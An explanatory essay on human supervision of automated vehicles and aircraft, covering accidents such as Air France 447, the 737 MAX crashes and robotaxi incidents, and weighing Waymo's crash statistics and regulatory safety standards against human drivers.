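On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against pilot error. The captain had just left the cockpit, so two co-pilots were at the controls. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA, the French investigation authority, as finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path.

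The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, and the captain returned after about a minute and a half, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning may have added to their confusion, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

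The pilots were supposed to recognise that the airspeed was unreliable and follow a procedure based on holding a known pitch and engine power. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012) lists their failure to connect the lost airspeed with that procedure among the steps that led to the accident. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that they had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It also notes that EASA had recognised the severity of the known icing problem but had not required airlines to replace the probes.

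According to Aviation Safety Network, the aircraft had completed 2,644 flights and 18,870 hours before the accident. This shows how much flying can precede such an accident, though not that the earlier flights were free of trouble. The BEA studied more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbuses had the same fault, losing reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and all of those flights continued safely.

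### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety assessment for the Boeing 737 MAX included the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service in May 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

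On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down because the one sensor it relied on gave false readings. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. It operated only while pilots flew by hand, so these crews were not watching an autopilot, but they were the fallback when MCAS failed.

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice an unwanted movement of the tail and counter it, if necessary by cutting off power to the motor that moved it. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major", a category the FAA allows at most once per 100,000 flight hours. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. The crews in the accidents also faced a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and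 conflicting speed and altitude readings. A US congressional committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted tail movement in a simulator.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals, and he didn't know what was pushing the nose down. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Anyone counting interventions would have recorded each of the captain's corrections as a success.

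The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut off power to the tail motor, as those instructions said, but left the engines near take-off power. The aircraft was soon flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. The flight data indicate that they then restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

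Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidance but were wrong. Investigators disagreed more about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report attributed it to MCAS, while the NTSB argued that the report should also have given weight to how the crew managed engine power and the tail.

### Robotaxis with a monitor or a remote driver

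Crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis have been less serious, but some happened because a person took over. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. Two of the 19 involved injuries, and one of those two put someone in hospital. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla, and a reported crash may not have been the robotaxi's fault. The count also doesn't include the miles driven with monitors, so it gives no crash rate and can't show how often the monitors prevented a crash.

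Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which someone was driving the car remotely while a safety monitor sat inside. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote driver took control, sped up, went over the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Neither car had passengers. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the monitors tried to prevent the crashes.

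By November 2026, Motorhead had found five Tesla crashes that happened while a remote driver was in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote driver took over. The stopped car was fairly safe, even if it was blocking traffic, until the remote driver drove it into something. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Those companies use remote staff for advice, so the comparison shows that Tesla uses remote staff differently, but it doesn't show which arrangement is safer overall.

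Tesla marked its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five reports. In two of them, it mentioned the remote driver only in the written narrative. An analyst who relied on the data fields would therefore count some human driving errors as errors by the driving system.

### Where each response broke down

To correct a machine, a supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, choose the right action and carry it out in time.

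| Accident | Time available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds | The driver noticed with about 1 second left |
| Mountain View | About 6 seconds | The driver apparently never noticed |
| Air France 447 | About 4½ minutes | The crew noticed but misunderstood |
| Lion Air 610 | About 11 minutes from take-off | The crew resisted the movement without finding the cause |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 6 minutes from take-off | The crew used the right switches but could not move the tail by hand |

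A camera that warned drivers when they looked away might have helped the drivers in Tempe and Mountain View, but not the three airline crews, who were fully occupied with the problem. A few more seconds to react could have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but the Air France crew had minutes and still did not identify the stall.

Only some of these accidents followed a long run without trouble. The Mountain View driver had corrected the same error four days earlier. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. They cut off power to the tail motor and reached their destination, but did not record the cutoff in the maintenance log. Both cases suggest that companies should treat a successful correction as a warning and make sure engineers and the next supervisor hear about it.

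The accidents also differ in what would have happened without a supervisor. The cars in Tempe and Mountain View would have crashed anyway, and MCAS would probably have brought down the Lion Air flight sooner without the captain's corrections, so these accidents count as misses. The remote drivers hit things with cars that had mostly been standing still, so their crashes belong in c, the rate of crashes that supervisors cause. Air France 447 has elements of both. The autopilot had disconnected, so somebody had to take over, but the aircraft was in level flight until the pilot pulled the nose up.

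### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose cases because they ended badly. The two swerves that the Mountain View driver corrected are known only because he died after a third, and the NTSB reviewed only 15 days of his morning commutes. He failed to correct one of those three swerves. But if other Tesla drivers had corrected another 300 swerves at the same place, the miss rate there would have been one in 303. Nobody investigated those drivers, so the number of swerves they corrected is unknown.

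Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a supervisor. Once investigators know that a pedestrian was in the road, her path seems the obvious thing to watch, but the driver would have had a whole street to scan. The NTSB partly allowed for this in its Tempe investigation, noting that even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian as early as the car did, because the car was still coming out of a curve.

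Supervisors' accounts can also be unreliable. The Tempe driver told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The video, the tablet's data and the streaming records contradicted her. Without these records, the official account might have been different. Yet the NTSB notes that no rule requires cars to record how their automation was operating.

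A single case can still disprove a claim that supervisors always respond correctly, such as Boeing's assumption about pilots, but not a claim that they respond correctly 99% of the time.

### Blaming the supervisor

Blaming the supervisor can hide faults in the design. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had chosen to suppress its own system's emergency braking, disable Volvo's and put only one person in the car. Dismissing the driver would not have changed those decisions. The changes Uber later made to the car and its software might have saved the pedestrian even with the same driver looking at her phone.

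Watching television at the wheel of a test car is obvious misconduct, and Uber had trained this driver and forbidden her to use her phone. Her responsibility matters when a court decides whether to punish her, but much less when estimating risk, because people do use their phones at the wheel, and Uber had already caught 18 of its own drivers doing so.

A design that relies on a supervisor has to account for that person's known limits, just as it does for the failure rate of a brake or a sensor. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a human-factors paper on the Mountain View crash, calls for regulators to set minimum requirements for how partially automated cars share control with their drivers. A company that counts on its drivers to catch 95% of hazardous errors should have evidence for that figure from drivers who are bored, trust the car and have a phone within reach.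 It should also show how the car will handle the other 5%.

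## Cars that run without a driver on board

When a car has nobody on board to take over, its crashes per mile are a direct measure of its unsupervised failure rate. Waymo has by far the longest such record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

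### Waymo's crashes against the human rate

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
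| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the differences (55, 357 and 841 fewer crashes), and the counts here are calculated from those. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own count.

Chance can't explain gaps this large, but the top row counts only three crashes, so a few more could change the result. Waymo includes a crash in that row only when a police report confirms a serious injury or a death, and marks the case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. If Waymo later added six crashes to the three, the reduction would be 84%.

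The reduction in serious crashes rose from 94% in March to 95% in June, but this doesn't show that the cars improved. Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes over the first 220 million miles, which implies that three occurred. The June figure also implies three, so the next 51 million miles added none. There was an even chance of that if the crash rate hadn't changed. The figures also pool every software version Waymo has run without a driver, so they don't show how safe the next version will be.

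Most of the reduction in airbag crashes came at intersections, where Waymo had 12 crashes with other vehicles, compared with 241 expected. It had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with 54 expected. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 41%, with 34 compared with 57 expected. A robotaxi has less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it runs a red light.

### How the human benchmark works

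Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because denser areas have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% of human crashes that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

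The crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers both count crashed vehicles per mile. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts as two crashed vehicles, and the total mileage includes the miles of both. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each human crash once, while counting every Waymo in a crash, would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

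Waymo chose this method itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provided one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took their human crash rates from police records for whole urban areas and did not weight them towards the districts where Waymo drives.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the human injury rates from Teoh and colleagues match Waymo's benchmark almost exactly once they include the same allowance for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, their rate would be about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles after the allowance, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but would be 64% below the rate from Teoh and colleagues. The two human rates cover different years and boundaries, and it is reasonable for Waymo's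 benchmark to give more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. But a sceptic should start with San Francisco, because the choice of benchmark changes the result most there.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. So the researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They kept the 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes that met this test.

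The crashes the researchers kept gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The sorting was subjective, but if the researchers had kept twice as many crashes, Waymo's overall rate would still have been 37% lower than the human one.

The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, though three crashes were too few to show much either way. Waymo's longer record includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

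Waymo's peer-reviewed evidence ends at 56.7 million miles. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over that distance with human benchmarks, using the method Waymo still uses. Of the 11 crash types, collisions with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, as in the newer data. Peer reviewers examined the method but have not examined each quarterly update.

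*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies with the mix among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit it from behind. For human-driven cars, the two are equally common. These results agree with the pattern in Waymo's data, but because the comparison doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

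All of these studies depend on what the companies report. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, and the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle, but when Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, it recognised only 7 of them. A human reader might do better, but the wording could influence people too. Airbag crashes would be hard to hide this way, because the law requires companies to report them.

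### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

Robotaxis often travel empty between customers, when a crash can't injure anyone inside. About half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of driverless crashes with people on board and in 14% of crashes with the car empty. He calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between crashes of driverless cars and crashes of human-driven cars.

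This weakens Waymo's injury figure but doesn't invalidate it. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to injure someone as the crashes with people on board in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Empty trips also add miles, but even if a robotaxi drove twice as far as a private car would have, there would be about 64% fewer airbag crashes.

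Waymo may also drive in easier conditions than human drivers do. The comparison leaves out freeways and snow for both, but it does not adjust for time of day or speed limit. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened where the limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human ones. Waymo may therefore spend more time on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to be severe. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, so its cars don't seem to avoid driving at night.

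The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Insurance data can adjust for the age of the cars. Jang reports a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. No crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

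Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, reports that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before contact and that the child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

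According to the model, the car reacted faster, but this does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles an hour outside a school at drop-off time. Federal investigators are examining whether the car took enough care given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, according to *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life.

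### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison. But its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most 3 of its crashes in the five areas were fatal, unless another was left out because its police report was missing.

At least one fatal crash involving a Waymo happened in the five areas by the end of June 2026. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims involving robots. Another death came after June 2026 and outside the five areas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man that August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite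 lane. Neither account describes an error by the Waymo. Both crashes still belong in a count made regardless of fault, because the figures for human drivers include cars that were hit in the same way.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice the national death rate used earlier, partly because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

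Only one fatal crash would be good statistical evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, but three would not be, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The estimate of 6 expected fatal crashes may also be too high if Waymo's cars keep to slower streets. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they assumed that nobody would die.

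Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but these simulations can't reveal deaths it might cause through mistakes that human drivers don't make.

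### The people a driverless car can call

A driverless Waymo can request advice from a remote human assistant, which gives it a limited fallback. Waymo says this assistance was part of the design from the beginning and is one reason the company has been able to expand safely. It also says an outside audit found the assistance in line with the industry's best practices, but it gives no figure for how often the cars request it.

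Kyle Vogt, chief executive of Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis until 2023, wrote in November 2023 that remote assistants were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. This percentage doesn't show how many requests the assistants handled. At 3%, a car receives help for 108 seconds in every hour, which could be spent on one long problem or twenty brief questions.

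Remote assistants probably prevent few sudden crashes, because a car doesn't request help with a hazard it hasn't recognised. Waymo's crash record is therefore a fair measure of how the cars handle emergencies on their own. But it is a poor guide to how well the service would run without assistants, because cars that stopped when their software couldn't find a way to proceed might stay stopped or make a worse manoeuvre to get moving again.

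The form used for federal crash reports does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In reports from 2021 to 2024, Waymo listed its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise listed its own as having a remote one. Jang found that searching for driverless crashes by selecting "none" for operator would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.

The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on whether its cars ask for help independently of one another. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 3% of the time. On average, 30 need it at once. If their requests are independent, that number typically varies by about 5, so 45 assistants would nearly always be enough. But if one event makes a tenth of the cars ask together, 55 of the 100 requests would have to wait.

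### When the whole fleet has the same problem

Something close to Koopman's hypothetical about a city whose traffic lights all fail happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out lights across the city. Thubron describes clusters of Waymo cars motionless at intersections, although their software was supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo later explained that its cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm before they crossed, and that the outage had caused a surge of these requests and a backlog.

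A stopped car can endanger other people, though stopping is usually safer than driving blindly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to cause an injury or deploy an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive round a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Human crash records also omit vehicles that nobody hits, so the contact rule is consistent. But if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do, leaving out crashes without contact will favour the robotaxis.

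The longest-lasting fault involves school buses. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after video showed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around the front of a bus that was unloading children. Waymo said all its cars were running corrected software by 17 November, and it filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars.

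Later incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, even though Waymo knew of the fault and had video evidence and the school district's help. The update may still have had some effect, because Waymo's fleet was growing and people were watching for the problem by then, both of which could have raised the number of reported incidents.

Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so they do not raise its crash rate. But bzh.life reports about 20 incidents in Austin, and 20 passes without harm are still compatible with up to a 14% chance of hitting someone on each pass. The danger would show up in a crash count only after a car had hit a child. Any judgement about removing the driver therefore has to include traffic violations and near misses.

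Shared software can also make a fault quick to fix. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated all 3,791 cars had the same defect. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day and sent every car an interim update. Nobody could correct 3,791 human drivers that fast, though they would not all have had the same fault.

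Some failures have nothing to do with the driving software. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious crashes up to mid-2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off in Austin. The passenger had a minor injury. A driver might have felt the wheel wobbling and pulled over, or might have noticed nothing. A company that removes the driver needs another way to detect such warning signs.

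### Cruise

Cruise nearly matched Waymo's disengagement rate in 2020, but its driverless service ended after a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

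Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a crash as a safety measure, and this is normally the right thing to do. A safety driver would almost certainly have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. Years of disengagement reports could hardly have exposed the fault, because it required a rare kind of crash followed by a decision that a person on board would have overridden.

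California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's record contained other warnings besides the dragging. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 9. Without mileage data they could not calculate a crash rate, but Cruise would have needed about 17 million driverless miles to match the human rate they found for San Francisco, and it had announced only about 5 million. The comparison is rough because many of those miles were in the busiest parts of the city, where people also crash more often. It still suggests that Cruise's cars were much further behind Waymo's than their disengagement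 rates implied.

### Tesla

In January 2026, Tesla began running cars in Austin without anyone on board to supervise them. Understanding Robots reports that there were a handful at first and about 25 in Texas by April. By October, Tesla had 578 Model Y cars and 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, registered for its Texas service. It is not known how many of the Model Y cars were driverless.

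Motorhead's count of federal reports includes 24 Tesla robotaxi crashes without a monitor on board up to September 2026. Tesla has not published the driverless mileage needed to turn this into a rate. The rate would be 24 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 1 million miles, and 2.4 if they had driven 10 million. Even with the mileage, someone would have to sort the reports by severity, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, before comparing them with human drivers' crashes.

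Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have such crashes no more often than human drivers do under Waymo's benchmark. If each car drove roughly 1,000 miles a week, as Waymo's cars do on average, 158 Cybercabs would take about 21 months to cover that distance, and a fleet of 700 would take less than five months. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are more common, so they could give an earlier indication. The 158 cars would need about 12 weeks without one to show the same for that type of crash.

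Understanding Robots treats Tesla's expansion as a credible signal that the company believes its system is safe enough. That belief is some evidence of safety, because Tesla has seen its own test data and a bad crash would do the company serious harm. But Cruise had the same incentives and was also expanding until October 2023.

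## Reliability figures for removing the human

How reliable a car must be to drive without a human depends on how much harm people decide to accept. Regulators and developers have given several answers, but few are numerical.

### Safer than which driver

The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, which reported on self-driving cars in 2022, consulted on three safety standards. A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on its draft safety principles.

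The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because governments already count deaths and estimate mileage. An industry white paper quoted by Koopman and Widen uses "positive risk balance" for the goal of having fewer crashes, on average, than an average human driver. If cars that meet this goal replace average driving, fewer people die. But if a careful driver's own death rate at the wheel is half the average, a robotaxi 20% safer than average would be 60% more dangerous for her than driving herself.

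The case for using a sober, attentive driver as the standard is that the law already expects people to drive that way. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that Britain's legal benchmark for human drivers is "careful and competent". But no crash rate exists for such drivers, so the car's rate cannot be compared with theirs.

Some developers aim for a fixed multiple of human safety, such as ten or a hundred times. A multiple leaves a margin for errors in the benchmark and for faults that testing missed. The UK consultation also cites a DG Cities survey which found that setting the standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. But demonstrating a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many miles, or 2.75 billion without a death.

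An absolute limit caps the number of deaths instead of the rate. If a company may cause one death a year, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year could be nine times as deadly as human drivers and still comply, while a fleet that drives a billion miles would have to be 11 times as safe as human drivers. The limit becomes stricter as the fleet grows, which makes sense if the aim is to restrict the total harm one company can do. A limit of zero would keep the cars off the road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that engineers can reduce the risk to a tolerable level but never eliminate it, and that laws written as if the risk could be eliminated may block the technology completely.

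### Whether waiting costs lives

Suppose self-driving cars could take over 10 billion of the miles people drive in a country each year. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 109 people die on those trips annually. Cars that were 20% safer would save about 22 of them. If regulators wait five years for a nearly perfect car instead, about 109 people will die over that time whom the 20% safer cars would have saved.

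The UK government makes a milder version of this argument. It expects that a standard above careful and competent driving would delay self-driving cars and the safety benefits they should bring.

The calculation assumes that somebody already knows the cars are 20% safer. Showing that from deaths takes about 5 billion miles of driving, so the country would find out only after about six months of full deployment. If the cars were 50% more dangerous than people, they would kill an extra 55 people a year. This risk justifies starting with a small fleet but not waiting for perfection, since waiting doesn't add any of the miles needed to measure safety.

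Another objection is that total deaths can fall while the risk to some road users rises. Suppose that 87 of the 109 people who die each year are in cars and 22 are walking or cycling. The new cars might cut deaths among occupants to 57 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 30. The total would still fall by 20%, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, who get none of the convenience, would rise by more than a third. This would breach the draft UK principles, under which self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

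Human drivers also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, so this objection does not show that the cars should stay off the road. But it does mean that an overall average isn't enough, and checking each group separately takes more data. If pedestrians and cyclists account for a fifth of deaths, comparing their death rate as precisely as the overall one takes about five times as many miles.

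### From accepted deaths to accepted errors

Engineers can't design to a death rate directly, so they have to convert it into a permitted rate of hazardous errors. The conversion takes four steps, using invented values except for the human death rate:

1. Start with the accepted rate, here the human one of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. Set aside a share for deaths that better driving software can't prevent, such as those caused by a speeding driver who hits the car from behind. If that share is half, 0.545 deaths per 100 million miles remain.
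3. Divide by the chance that an uncorrected hazardous error kills someone. If it is 1 in 100, the car may make 54.5 uncorrected errors per 100 million miles, or one every 1.8 million miles.
4. Divide by the share of errors that automatic safeguards fail to stop. If they stop nine in ten, the main software may make a hazardous error every 183,000 miles.

With a safety driver who misses 5% of the errors that get past the safeguards, the same software could make one such error every 9,200 miles without exceeding the accepted death rate. Without the driver, it would have to make these errors 20 times less often. This comparison ignores any crashes the driver causes.

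A rate of one error per 183,000 miles is much easier to test than a death rate. By the rule of three, about 550,000 miles without a hazardous error would be enough to show it, provided that the company recognised every error, including those its drivers corrected. But the allowable error rate depends on the fractions in steps 3 and 4. If one uncorrected error in 20 kills someone, the software can make no more than one hazardous error every 917,000 miles. A company can estimate these fractions from simulation and from crashes, but it can't be sure of them before the cars have driven a long way.

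### Miles, hours and one in a billion

Road safety figures are usually per mile and aviation figures per hour. Multiplying a rate per mile by the average speed gives a rate per hour. At 30 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours.

| Human rate, 2013 | Per 100 million miles | Average hours between events at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 3.1 million |
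| Reported injuries | 77 | 43,000 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 17,500 |

If the death rate per mile stays the same, the rate per hour is twice as high at 60 miles an hour as at 30, although a trip over the same distance is no more dangerous.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 such conditions is therefore allowed one catastrophic failure every 10 million hours, only about three times the average driving time between road deaths. Comparing the limit for a single condition with the human rate on the road makes aviation look about 300 times stricter.

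Even that comparison is poor. The road figure includes deaths from every cause, while the aviation limit excludes pilots' mistakes and bad weather. The aviation limit also counts failures instead of deaths, and one failure could kill everyone on board. At 500 miles an hour, an aircraft covers 5 billion miles in those 10 million hours, compared with about 92 million miles per death on the road, so the threefold gap per hour becomes more than fiftyfold per mile.

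A fairer way to apply the aviation method is to divide the car's total allowed death rate among its failure conditions. If 100 failure conditions equally shared the death rate of human drivers, each could cause about three deaths per billion hours, which is close to the aviation figure. But nobody can list all the ways a self-driving car may misinterpret a street, so nobody knows how many failure conditions to divide the total among.

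### What the rules require

The most prominent figure is the test mileage in California's April 2026 rules. A company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each phase. These are minimum distances, and the rules set no maximum failure rate. The company must also submit a safety case, and the DMV must find that the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington notes that the rules don't define this term.

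Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The draft principles, published in June 2026, adopt a competence standard set at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

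The government considered requiring automated vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. *Automated vehicles* explains that early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons for not demanding a crash rate before launch, but weaker reasons for having no figure afterwards, when the government has to report every year on how safely the vehicles are driving.

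A behavioural standard also assumes that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether automated lane-keeping systems should drive as well as someone qualified to start training as a driving examiner. Examiners can judge a person in a short drive because they can assume the candidate will recognise, for example, a child in a Halloween costume. They can't assume this about a machine, and the test may not include such a child.

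The United Nations rules combine a competence standard with a safety case. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The UK consultation, written just before the vote, expected the UN Regulation to take effect in early 2027. The Regulation requires a self-driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor their vehicles in service.

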